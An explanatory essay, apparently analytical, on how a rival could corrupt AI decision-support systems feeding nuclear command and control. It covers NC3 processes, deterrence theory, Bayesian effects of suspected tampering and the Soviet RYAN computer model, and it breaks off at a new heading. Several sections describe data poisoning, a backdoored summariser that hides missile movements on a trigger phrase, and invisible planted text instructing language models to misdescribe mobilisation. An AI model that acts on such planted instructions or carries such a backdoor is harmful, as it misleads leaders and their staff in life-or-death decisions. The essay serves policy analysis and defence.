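# Exploiting a rival's reliance on AI advisors in nuclear crisis decisions

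## How AI advice reaches a leader in a nuclear crisis

Leaders of nuclear-armed states depend on a chain of sensors, software, analysts and officers to learn whether an attack is under way and what they can do about it. AI may do a growing share of that work. An AI adviser, in the broad sense, is any AI system whose output shapes what a leader or the leader's staff believe or consider, whether or not they know AI was involved. Much of this software is decision support, which gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes options, for a human who decides. A stronger adversary that could corrupt these systems might prevent or distort a decision to retaliate without attacking any missiles. It could try to cause false reassurance (a report that no attack is under way when one is) or a false alarm (a report of an attack that is not happening).

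Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), describes deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that the aggressor would face unacceptable consequences. The threat works only if the aggressor believes that its victim could still strike back after a first attack, an ability strategists call a secure second-strike capability. Submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land provide much of this capability because they are hard for an attacker to find. Retaliation also requires someone with authority to learn of the attack, decide on a response and get an order through to the surviving forces.

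Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links used to make and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons. Far more is public about the US system than about any other, and arrangements differ. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, note that India and Pakistan place their arsenals under collective bodies. The US Department of Defense lists five NC3 functions in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning produces and updates the strike plans. Decision-making covers review and consultation when a leader considers using the weapons. Force direction carries out the leader's decision, including a decision to stop, and force management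 keeps crews and weapons ready. Advice reaches the leader through monitoring, planning and decision-making, so a corrupt AI adviser would affect these functions most directly. Cortino and Murphy expect all five functions to become hard to separate in a crisis, as people try to reconcile conflicting reports in limited time.

### From the sensor to the order

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what would happen if a rival fired ballistic missiles at the United States. Infrared sensors on US satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would process the data and send it to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which warns of attacks on the continent; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for the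 nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

Officers then must work out what the signal means. The U.S. Department of Defense divides this work into four steps. In surveillance, sensors on the ground and in orbit detect and report events. Correlation combines their data with intelligence about anything that might be hostile. In the warning step, officers look at automated displays and check them by talking to the crews at the sensor sites. Assessment is a judgement of how likely an attack is to be in progress. For North America, that judgement depends partly on the sensors and partly on whether NORAD's commander thinks the information is valid.

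Throughout this process, a safeguard called dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, to confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it won't produce a missile track on radar. According to Knight-Boyle, US ground radars can detect a long-range missile about ten minutes after launch, though the exact time depends on the launch site.

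It is less clear how strict the rule is in practice. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the rule less strictly, as a process that draws on two independent sources to reach an assessment. Knight-Boyle points out that a president could hear of a possible attack within minutes and order a launch before the ground radars had provided any data.

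A strict rule that both kinds of sensor must confirm an attack gives excellent protection against false alarms but makes false reassurance slightly easier, which matters to anyone who wants to corrupt the system. A false alarm must appear on both kinds of sensor to be confirmed, while a real attack goes unconfirmed if either kind misses it. To use invented figures, if each kind independently raises a false alarm once in a thousand cases, both will do so together once in a million. If each misses one real attack in a thousand, about two in a thousand will go unconfirmed.

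If the officers are confident enough, they open an emergency conference over secure lines. Normally this moves up from advisers to senior officials and only then to the president. In a massive surprise attack, STRATCOM's commander or the duty officer at the Pentagon would probably bring the president in immediately. Some of the president's top advisers might be out of reach, and the president may ignore the rest, since US policy gives the president sole authority to order nuclear use.

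The commander of STRATCOM would probably brief the president on the options. A military aide carries a briefcase containing the "black book" of preplanned strikes, which officials simplified after President Carter complained that it was too dense. Preparing this short list of options takes years. Presidents set objectives, planners choose targets and match weapons to them, lawyers review the results, and STRATCOM revises the plans continually as targets appear or disappear. The president can choose a listed option, ask for a new one or wait. STRATCOM can prepare a new option fairly quickly if it involves few weapons, but not if it needs hundreds.

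To order a launch, the president proves his identity with a code on a plastic card. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Crews check the message's codes against their own before launching, and nobody can recall a missile once it is launched. Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarines could fire after about fifteen.

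### Ten minutes or several weeks

All of this has to happen within the incoming missiles' flight time if the leader wants to launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces puts that flight time at around 30 minutes from Russian territory, and perhaps half as long from a submarine near the US coast. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Ronald Reagan put the time at six minutes in his memoirs, which Knight-Boyle quotes.

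Even with a 30-minute flight time, the schedule is tight. The radars confirm the attack after ten minutes, the president has ten to decide, sending the order takes one and firing the silo missiles takes two, which adds up to 23 minutes. That leaves seven for the officers' assessment and for getting the president on the line. A 15-minute flight is too short for all these steps unless the radars report sooner or the president decides without them. With either flight time, nobody involved has much time to ask how software arrived at its answer.

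The president can, however, always wait for the attack to land instead of acting in those minutes. Waiting is less risky for a state with a secure second-strike capability than for one without. This limits what a short false reassurance can do. The leader may lose the chance to launch on warning, but the reassurance does not hide the explosions that follow. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US warning system also takes in data from sensors that detect nuclear detonations.

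Many nuclear decisions would not begin with missiles in the air. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025), by a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, contrasts the minutes leaders have under launch on warning with crises in which they have days or weeks to deliberate. Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, told Knight-Boyle that a president would most likely raise the use of nuclear weapons during a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed adversary. Missile flight time would not limit deliberation then, so the command centre can ask questions and call a full conference, and the president may consult allies.

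A slow crisis gives people more chances to catch a suspicious report, but it also gives the attacker more time to feed the system misleading information. The advice that matters most depends on the time available. When a leader has ten minutes to decide, a sensor reading dominates. Over three weeks, the leader forms a view of the rival from intelligence summaries, forecasts of the rival's next moves and staff papers on possible responses, all of which language models can help write.

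### Where AI could enter

Automation is not new to nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues list four kinds, none of which makes the decision to launch: algorithms that combine sensor feeds and characterise threats, software that tracks force readiness, programs that show commanders their options and the consequences, and systems that compose the launch message once a human has decided.

Newer AI could enter this path at several further points. Pattern-recognition models could separate possible launches from normal activity in raw sensor signals. Fusion models could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture and tell real warheads from decoys. Language models could condense intelligence reports for staff who have no time to read them. Predictive models could simulate how a conflict might unfold and estimate what the rival intends. Planning tools could suggest courses of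 action and reorder target lists as new intelligence comes in.

Data fusion needs particular care because it can weaken dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensors relying on different physics must confirm an attack warning. The rule works only if the infrared satellites and the radars fail independently. If a single model combines both streams and gives officers one verdict, an error in the model affects both, and the different physics of the sensors no longer helps. Officers keep the protection if they can still see the two feeds separately and have time to look at them.

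How much of this exists is uncertain. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of the subject is classified and they inferred some likely uses from official statements and open literature. They think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated. Shanahan, writing two months later, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, but he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems.

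Those neighbouring systems may well matter more. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that NC3 in the United States consists of some 250 separate systems, but a much larger body of ordinary intelligence, planning and office software feeds it. Shanahan's examples are image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and language models that help staff frame a military problem. An analyst might ask a chatbot to condense fifty reports on activity at a rival's submarine bases. The summary could go into a regional assessment, and a paragraph of that assessment could go into a briefing for the president, with nothing to show that a machine wrote the paragraph. Shanahan worries that the people deciding whether to use nuclear weapons may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events.

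The U.S. Department of Defense says the warning system's sensors and equipment go through rigorous testing and certification. A general-purpose chatbot used by an analyst need not have gone through anything comparable, and a ban on AI inside NC3 would not remove it.

### How the advice could go wrong

An attacker can interfere with a model during training. Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the training data so that the model's later output is wrong in a way the attacker wants. For example, a rival might circulate doctored pictures of its missile trucks for years so that an image classifier learns to label loaded launchers as empty. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A summarising model with a backdoor could pass every test and then leave out missile movements whenever a certain phrase appears in the text.

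Input manipulation misleads a model while it is in use, without altering the model itself, through deceptive sensor signals, planted documents or hidden instructions in text that it reads. A rival could let US intelligence obtain a document with invisible text that instructs any language model to describe the rival's mobilisation as an exercise. Small changes to the input can be enough. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, recounts how graduate students in California made a consistently winning system play an Atari game badly by adding one or two random pixels to the screen. In other tests, rotating an object in a picture caused errors in some of the best image classifiers. Both results date from 2019 or earlier, so they illustrate a kind of weakness but do not show how easily current models would fail.

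People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. For example, an officer might recognise a missile plume on the infrared feed but dismiss it because the software has labelled it a forest fire. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The same officer might ignore a correct warning after one earlier false alarm. An attacker could exploit automation bias by forging a believable all-clear, or algorithm aversion by provoking false alarms until the staff ignore a system that works.

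Whether a rival could turn any of this into a different decision depends on a chain of four links:

1. The attacker gains access to an AI system, or influence over what the system learns from or reads.
2. The system's output changes in the way the attacker wants.
3. The officers, the staff or the leader believe the output.
4. The leader's decision differs from the one that he or she would otherwise have made.

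Each link presupposes the ones before it, so the chance that an attack succeeds is a product:

P(success) = P(access) × P(output changes, given access) × P(belief, given the changed output) × P(decision changes, given belief)

If the attack had a one-half chance of succeeding at each of four links, a number invented for illustration, it would work one time in sixteen. The odds also differ between the fast case and the slow one, because the slow case leaves time to check. A duty officer who can phone a radar station and hear that its crew is tracking missiles will not believe a false all-clear, even if the attacker has full control of the software that issued it.

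## What a stronger rival could gain by corrupting the advice, in theory

Most writing about AI and nuclear weapons deals with unintended wars. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes a search that found several hundred works on the subject since 2022. Outside the US military, the prevailing view was negative, because writers feared for strategic stability and expected more escalation, especially by accident. By contrast, a rival that corrupts a leader's advice to prevent retaliation is planning an attack, or a threat of one, and wants the victim not to launch its missiles.

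Geist and Lohn (2018) set out an early version of the argument in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation. They drew on three workshops in 2017 at which specialists in nuclear security and AI tried to picture the world up to 2040. In their view, AI could affect a nuclear decision without controlling any launchers. If a system could play parts of a military exercise better than any human, commanders would probably rate its suggestions at least as highly as those of their human advisers. An adversary could then mislead the commanders through the system.

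Geist and Lohn describe several ways to corrupt an AI advisor's advice. Hackers could alter the data going into the system or change its conclusions before they reach the screen. Insiders could tamper with the training data. A rival government could also corrupt that data without access to the system, by behaving for years in ways that set a false precedent. If it drove its missile trucks out of their garages every spring and never did anything with them, a model trained on those years would learn to classify such movements as harmless. A rival could also manipulate the model's inputs without access to the system. It might mobilise its forces in a certain pattern, or issue statements in a certain order, because it has worked out how they will affect the model's output.

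Advice on nuclear war is unusually hard to protect because the other side gains if the advice is wrong. There has also never been a nuclear exchange to learn from, so developers would have to train an AI adviser on simulations and exercises. Testers could guard only against attacks they had thought of. Geist and Lohn add that human advisers have no experience of nuclear exchanges either.

The worst outcome Geist and Lohn consider is a first strike by an adversary convinced that it can avoid retaliation by fooling the victim's AI. The adversary might think, for example, that it had found a combination of launches and trajectories that the software would classify as safe while the missiles were in flight. Geist and Lohn do not claim that such a combination exists, but the attacker only has to believe that it does. If the attacker is wrong, the alarm sounds as usual and the victim retaliates.

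The same flaw can help the weaker side. A state that fears a rival's AI is tracking its missile trucks could use similar tricks to hide them. Geist and Lohn point out that a state confident in these tricks would have less reason to fear a first strike.

### Persuasion as a way round retaliation

More recent writers have asked how superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would affect deterrence. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists three ways an attacker could escape retaliation. The attacker could destroy the victim's weapons or command system, intercept the missiles that survive, or convince the victim not to retaliate, which the essay calls "escalation management".

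The attacker could manage escalation by making a series of demands, each too small to seem worth a nuclear war, or by influencing the leader's judgement directly. In the essay's example, the United States wants independence for Taiwan. It builds up overwhelming conventional forces while using sophisticated propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat. This approach doesn't require hiding missiles from radar.

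The essay also gives reasons for doubt. It is hard to predict which demand will push a leader too far, because that depends on the leader's fears for the regime, domestic politics and even personal honour. An attacker would need AI that could accurately simulate or manipulate a particular leader. The essay tentatively predicts that leaders with their own AI advisers would be hard to manipulate, since they would trust those advisers more than the attacker's messages and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

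That defence assumes that the leader's own AI is sound. If the attacker has corrupted it, the leader's greater trust in it helps the attacker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give some reason to worry about this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced models, and warn that decision-makers who overlook such limits may rely too heavily on AI in a crisis. They add that a state might not know, when it enters a confrontation, that a rival's secret cyberattacks have already compromised it.

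### What the attacker would want the leader to do

During a strike, the attacker would want the victim's AI advisor to falsely reassure the victim. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six conditions for a first strike that escapes retaliation, one of which is stopping the victim from launching on warning. Missile silos do not move, so an attacker knows where to aim, but if the victim believes its sensors, it can launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive.

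Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but he thinks that software flaws found with the help of AI could still confuse the system, delay it or make people less confident in it. A short delay might be enough, because a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If software mislabelled the first signals as a satellite launch, and officers needed five minutes to find the error, half the flight time would be gone. The attacker would still have to meet Pimpale's other conditions, which include finding every submarine and mobile launcher.

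In a slower crisis, the attacker might prefer advice that favours delay or concession. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the outcome of a crisis between nuclear-armed states depends less on who has more weapons than on who is willing to run the higher risk of nuclear escalation. If that is right, a corrupt adviser could do a lot of damage by misjudging the rival's willingness to take that risk.

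Suppose a rival blockades an island and the victim's staff ask a language model to compare four responses. A corrupted model could describe the rival as ready to fight to the end, give the highest casualty estimates for every response except negotiation, and rank negotiation first, all without stating anything false about missiles. The staff could not use radar to check this advice, because it depends on the rival's resolve, which nobody can measure quickly. The attacker would gain less than by disarming the victim, but it would also risk less, because bad political advice is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

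A rival might also try to make the staff distrust their system, which would not require controlling what the software reports. It could leak evidence of a break-in, real or invented, or cause a series of small errors. When the system later issued a true warning, the officers might spend the available time arguing about whether to believe it.

### Why the attacker fears a false alarm

An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation has a strong reason not to cause a false alarm during a crisis. If the victim believes that missiles are on their way, it may launch its own. It could use its whole arsenal, because no first strike would have destroyed any of it.

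This limits the methods a careful attacker can use. The attacker needs an error that goes in only one direction, and needs to know before the crisis that it will. Simply breaking the warning system may cause false alarms as well as missed launches. For example, a change meant to make a model read missile plumes as forest fires might, in different weather, make it read forest fires as missile plumes.

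A third state that wanted two rivals to fight, however, might welcome a false alarm, and Rendall and colleagues mention deception by third parties as one of the dangers of advanced AI. An attacker might also provoke minor alarms in quiet times to teach staff to ignore the system, at the risk that someone would take one seriously.

### States that can afford to wait

A country whose nuclear force can survive an attack does not need warning to retaliate. If enough submarines are at sea, a leader who has been misled for half an hour can still give the order once the explosions show that the advice was false.

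The damage from false reassurance during a strike depends on how much of a state's arsenal can survive. In an invented example, one state has 200 warheads in silos and 200 on submarines at sea. If falsely reassured, it would lose the 200 in silos but could still fire back with the other 200. A second state has 50 warheads, all at sites the attacker has located, and plans to launch them on warning. False reassurance could lead it to lose all 50 before launching any.

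Real submarine forces can be very hard to eliminate. Winter-Levy said that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would probably not achieve a meaningful victory if even one survived. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. Lalwani said that the commander of a British submarine follows set procedures to judge whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If it has, the commander opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Misleading the prime minister's staff would not change a letter already in the submarine's safe.

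Russia's Perimeter system dates from the Soviet period, and accounts of it differ. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically on signs that an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Geist and Lohn write that Soviet leaders seem to have rejected full automation in favour of a version that passed launch authority to field commanders and always required a human. Under either version, an attacker that destroyed the leadership could still face retaliation.

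States with vulnerable forces, or with plans to launch on warning, are the most exposed to false reassurance. Russia is a complicated case because it has submarines and mobile missiles as well as silos. Geist and Lohn argue that its leaders came to fear that their mobile missiles were vulnerable and invested again in large silo-based ones, which would probably not survive a first strike without active defences. They consider this close to a policy of launching while an attack is under way. Such a policy makes Russia more dependent on its warning system, which makes that system a more attractive target for rivals.

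A secure force, such as submarines, gives less protection against the slower kinds of manipulation. It ensures that a leader can retaliate, but corrupted intelligence can still mislead the leader about whether a threat is serious, whether an ally is worth defending and when to give way. An explosion proves that an attack has happened, but if the weapon arrived by ship or truck instead of by missile, the leader would depend on intelligence to learn who sent it, and that intelligence could also be corrupted.

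### An operation that nobody can rehearse

Attackers normally test a weapon before relying on it, but Winter-Levy pointed out that a state cannot test malicious software on a rival's real nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a first strike. The state would have to build a replica, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of a highly secret system. The software would probably also need to stay inside the real network for a long time, which gives the defenders more chances to find it. These networks are probably among the best protected that any state has.

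An attacker that was 90% sure each of the four steps from access to a changed decision would work, if the earlier steps had succeeded, would have only a 66% chance of completing all four (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Few leaders would start a nuclear war if the deception their plan depended on had a one-in-three chance of failing.

An attacker can more easily practise on AI advisers outside the command network. If a rival's analysts use a commercial language model, the attacker can buy access to the same model and test thousands of planted documents until one produces the summary it wants. The attacker can learn how the model will describe a mobilisation, but not whether an experienced analyst will object or what the president will do after reading the briefing.

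Being discovered could also be dangerous. According to Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, Russia's long-standing doctrine held that even a conventional attack on its strategic assets could provoke a nuclear response. Those assets presumably include the networks that warn of an attack and command the nuclear forces. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine destroyed strategic bombers with drones, but losing some bombers does not stop a state from detecting an attack. Officers who found an intruder in their warning system during a crisis could not easily tell whether it was there to spy or to cover an imminent attack. Winter-Levy thought that anything resembling a cyberattack on nuclear command could set off an escalating spiral.

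The victim may also change its procedures in ways that defeat the attacker's plan. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that nuclear states that expected AI to threaten their arsenals could give more people the authority to launch, or adopt "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. With such a system, an attacker that paralysed the leadership would cause the launch it was trying to prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

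### The case that deterrence survives

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive AI because an attacker has to get so much right. To avoid retaliation, it must destroy the victim's weapons, disable its command system or stop its missiles, and the victim can counter progress on any of these. Many countermeasures are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks or driving launchers faster. The attacker would need every part of its plan to work together on the first attempt.

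The attacking country's leader would also have to believe the plan would work. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. She doubted that a president would accept the claim, let alone stake the country on it. A president would have the same doubt about an official's promise that Chinese officers would believe a forged all-clear.

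Winter-Levy called cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and the hardest to assess. He thought their main use might be to delay the victim's response while the attacker hunted for submarines and mobile launchers. Corrupt advice could serve the same purpose, but it would be part of a larger attack, and its value would depend on whether the rest of that attack worked.

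Strategists disagree about how much success the attacker needs. Under the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little because the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way might value giving the rival ten minutes of false reassurance even if it did not prevent all retaliation.

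Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion depends on states having time to adapt, and they accept that very rapid progress in AI could change it. A state cannot secretly cover the ocean floor with sensors, but it may gain a large advantage without its rivals noticing if it improves its software for analysing intelligence. Corrupting a rival's AI adviser would be similarly hard to notice, because the rival would see no new weapon and might not know that it needed a countermeasure.

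Their argument is stronger against a rival escaping all retaliation than against it making smaller gains. Winter-Levy did say that states have had very mixed results, at best, when they used cyber or information operations to force nuclear-armed opponents to give way, which is a good reason not to assume that manipulation works. But those operations tried to pressure leaders from outside, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if the pressure came from a briefing the leaders trusted.

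### Would a leader ask a machine?

Corrupting AI advice gains a rival nothing if leaders ignore it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would consult a machine about a nuclear strike or follow its advice against their own judgement. Leaders are confident in themselves, it says, and would not let AI choose a Supreme Court justice. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so an elected leader who wanted to rely on it for nuclear war could expect to lose power. Authoritarian leaders are less willing still to share decisions. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

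This is persuasive about who will make the final decision, but less so about whether AI will influence the discussion. At the workshops that Geist and Lohn describe, some participants were sure that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war. Others could easily imagine getting used to it, and the split seemed to be by age. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, already urges the US military to use language models to help it understand how a conflict might escalate. A president who never used such a model could still hear its conclusions from a general.

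Shanahan, the retired general who warned that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events, offers a reply that holds even if no one asks a machine for advice. An accidental or planted error in one of the many systems around nuclear command can pass into the next, and a small mistake may have large effects by the time it reaches a leader.

For example, an image classifier might label twelve loaded missile trucks as empty. An analyst enters the count in a database, a forecasting model uses the database to estimate the rival's readiness, and a language model writes a summary of the forecast that describes nothing unusual. An adviser who sees that the count, forecast and summary agree may take this as confirmation, even though all three depend on the same classification error.

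Shanahan also expects adversaries to target leaders more directly. They could circulate fake audio or video of a senior official making a statement during a crisis. They could also use language models to write disinformation that distorts the warning signs of an attack that analysts watch for, or that enters a military's internal messages. At a minimum, he thinks anyone who prepares an assessment that supports nuclear planning should have to disclose whether generative AI helped produce it. He wants officials to study these influences in advance, since a real crisis may leave no time to do so.

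Shanahan and AI Frontiers disagree less than they first appear to. AI Frontiers accepts that AI-driven deception could cause leaders to misjudge a situation, and says that realistic fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It also argues that governments will not trust AI with nuclear decisions, partly because AI is hard to protect from manipulation. But officials can act on that distrust only when they know they are looking at AI output. Neither Shanahan nor AI Frontiers estimates how often unlabelled AI material reaches a leader or changes a decision. Their disagreement depends far more on those two frequencies than on whether a president would knowingly consult a chatbot.

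### How suspicion alone can weaken a sound system

A rival may not need to corrupt a warning system if the victim suspects that it has. Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to work out the effect. For an alarm, the rule is:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the chance that an attack is under way, given that the alarm has sounded. The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose a leader in a crisis thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack, and the warning system detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 2% of cases where there is no attack.

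In 10,000 such cases there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 950 and miss 50. In the 9,000 cases without an attack, it would raise 180 false alarms and stay silent 8,820 times. Of the 1,130 alarms, 950 would be real, so an alarm means an 84% chance of attack. Of the 8,870 cases in which the system stayed silent, 50 would be attacks, or 0.6%. The leader can therefore rely on silence and take an alarm very seriously.

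Now suppose the leader believes there is a 20% chance that the rival will suppress the alarm when it attacks. The rival would hide 200 of the 1,000 attacks, and the system would miss another 40 on its own. Of the 9,060 cases in which the system is silent, 240, or 2.6%, would be attacks. Silence would still be reassuring, but the chance of an attack despite it would be more than four times as high as it was without suppression.

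Suppose instead the leader believes that someone fabricates an alarm in 10% of the cases without an attack. There would then be 900 fabricated alarms, plus 162 ordinary false alarms from the remaining 8,100 cases. Only 950 of the 2,012 alarms would be real, so the leader would put the chance of attack after an alarm at 47%.

| What the leader believes | Chance of attack after silence | Chance of attack after an alarm |
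|---|---|---|
| The system is sound | 0.6% | 84% |
| The rival may suppress alarms | 2.6% | 81% |
| Someone may fabricate alarms | 0.6% | 47% |
| Both | 2.9% | 42% |

Only the leader's beliefs differ across the four rows, and the sensors and software could be working perfectly in all of them. A leader prepared to launch on warning at 80% certainty would act on an alarm from a trusted system, but would hold back if fabrication seemed likely. A rival that wanted the leader to hold back could spread convincing rumours of a break-in without carrying one out.

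A leader who heard the rumours and no longer trusted the alarm to sound might also put forces on higher alert or let more officers launch on their own authority. Either step would make an accidental launch at the rival more likely. Actual tampering would not make a first strike safe at these odds either, because an attacker with a 20% chance of suppressing the alarm would still set it off in 76% of attacks.

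A second sensor can undo much of the damage if the leader trusts it and it fails independently of the first. Suppose it has the original error rates and nobody suspects the rival of tampering with it. If it also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 47% after a doubtful alarm to 98%. If both sensors are silent, the chance that the rival has hidden an attack falls from 2.6% to about 0.1%. These figures don't hold if one AI model interprets both sensors, because the sensors would no longer fail independently.

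## Historical cases of misled warning systems and falsified readings

Soviet and American officials have several times had to decide whether to believe a machine that indicated a nuclear attack. Declassified records and later interviews cover three such cases between 1979 and 1984, none of which shows any sign that a rival had tampered with the machine. In a fourth case, Stuxnet, attackers falsified what a rival's staff saw on their screens, but at a uranium plant rather than in a warning system.

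### A Soviet computer model of American power

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer program to judge whether the United States was becoming strong enough to risk a first strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is one of the most detailed accounts and is based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. It became public only in 2015, after a 12-year effort by the National Security Archive (2015), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

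The program used 40,000 weighted items of data. The Board did not know what the individual items were, but it understood that they covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received a monthly report.

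The program set the total power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its experts thought that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, have a comfortable margin at 70 and be in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score was 45. Because the American figure was always 100, growth in American power would lower the Soviet score even if the Soviet Union became no weaker. A 12.5% rise in American power would have been enough to lower it from 45 to 40.

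The score measured relative strength. KGB analysts treated Soviet weakness as dangerous because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. More accurate data could not have corrected that assumption. The program may even have been roughly right about the military balance. Similar simulations by US intelligence suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required.

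The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for direct signs of an attack. According to a history on the website Dedefensa, the KGB used its program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was, in effect, losing the Cold War. That May, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB chairman Yuri Andropov announced Operation RYAN, named for the Russian initials of "nuclear missile attack", according to the blog Unredacted (2014). In a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov said the KGB's main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike.

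Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described how Moscow's requests shaped the reports it received. Moscow sent its stations lists of possible signs of an attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. Officers who did not expect an attack reported these signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow became more alarmed and asked for more. Reports from twenty cities could look like twenty separate confirmations, even though the officers were all filling in the same list.

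Soviet forces prepared for a surprise attack by putting missile submarines on shorter notice and placing more emphasis in exercises on surviving a sudden strike. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its officers practised the release of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive has shown that some features of the exercise matched the signs RYAN's collectors were looking for. During the exercise, Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany stood ready around the clock with nuclear weapons on board, according to US intelligence records described in Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

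It is unclear how much the computer contributed to any of this. The Board found no military operation tied to the scores and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on them. The Board suspected that the program appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but offered no direct evidence. One sentence in its report mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Censors removed the preceding words, so readers cannot tell whether this was a plan or one informant's opinion.

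Historians also dispute how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In two 1984 estimates, US intelligence agencies said they believed strongly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. Some historians, quoted by the National Security Archive, have called the study of the war scare "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis" and complained that everyone relies on the same thin evidence. The Archive itself believes the Soviets were both posturing and afraid, and has published documents suggesting that some leaders exaggerated the danger to keep new US missiles out of Western Europe.

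The evidence that at least some leaders were afraid is fairly strong, because a government that only wanted propaganda would have had little reason to give the same warnings in secret directives and speeches. There is much weaker evidence that the computer caused the fear.

A successful attack has four links: access, a changed output, belief and a changed decision. RYAN provides evidence about the last two. Some leaders seem to have believed an alarming assessment that a machine helped to produce, and Soviet forces became readier for war, but nobody ordered a strike. The belief was slow to correct because claims about American intentions could not be checked with radar. The Board dates the return of calm to autumn 1984, more than three years after RYAN began.

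American analysts made the opposite mistake, and neither a computer nor an enemy misled them into it. In the Board's view, their 1984 estimates understated the risk of war to President Reagan, and the analysts did not acknowledge the growth of Soviet fears until February 1988, in an annex to another estimate.

### A simulated attack on live screens

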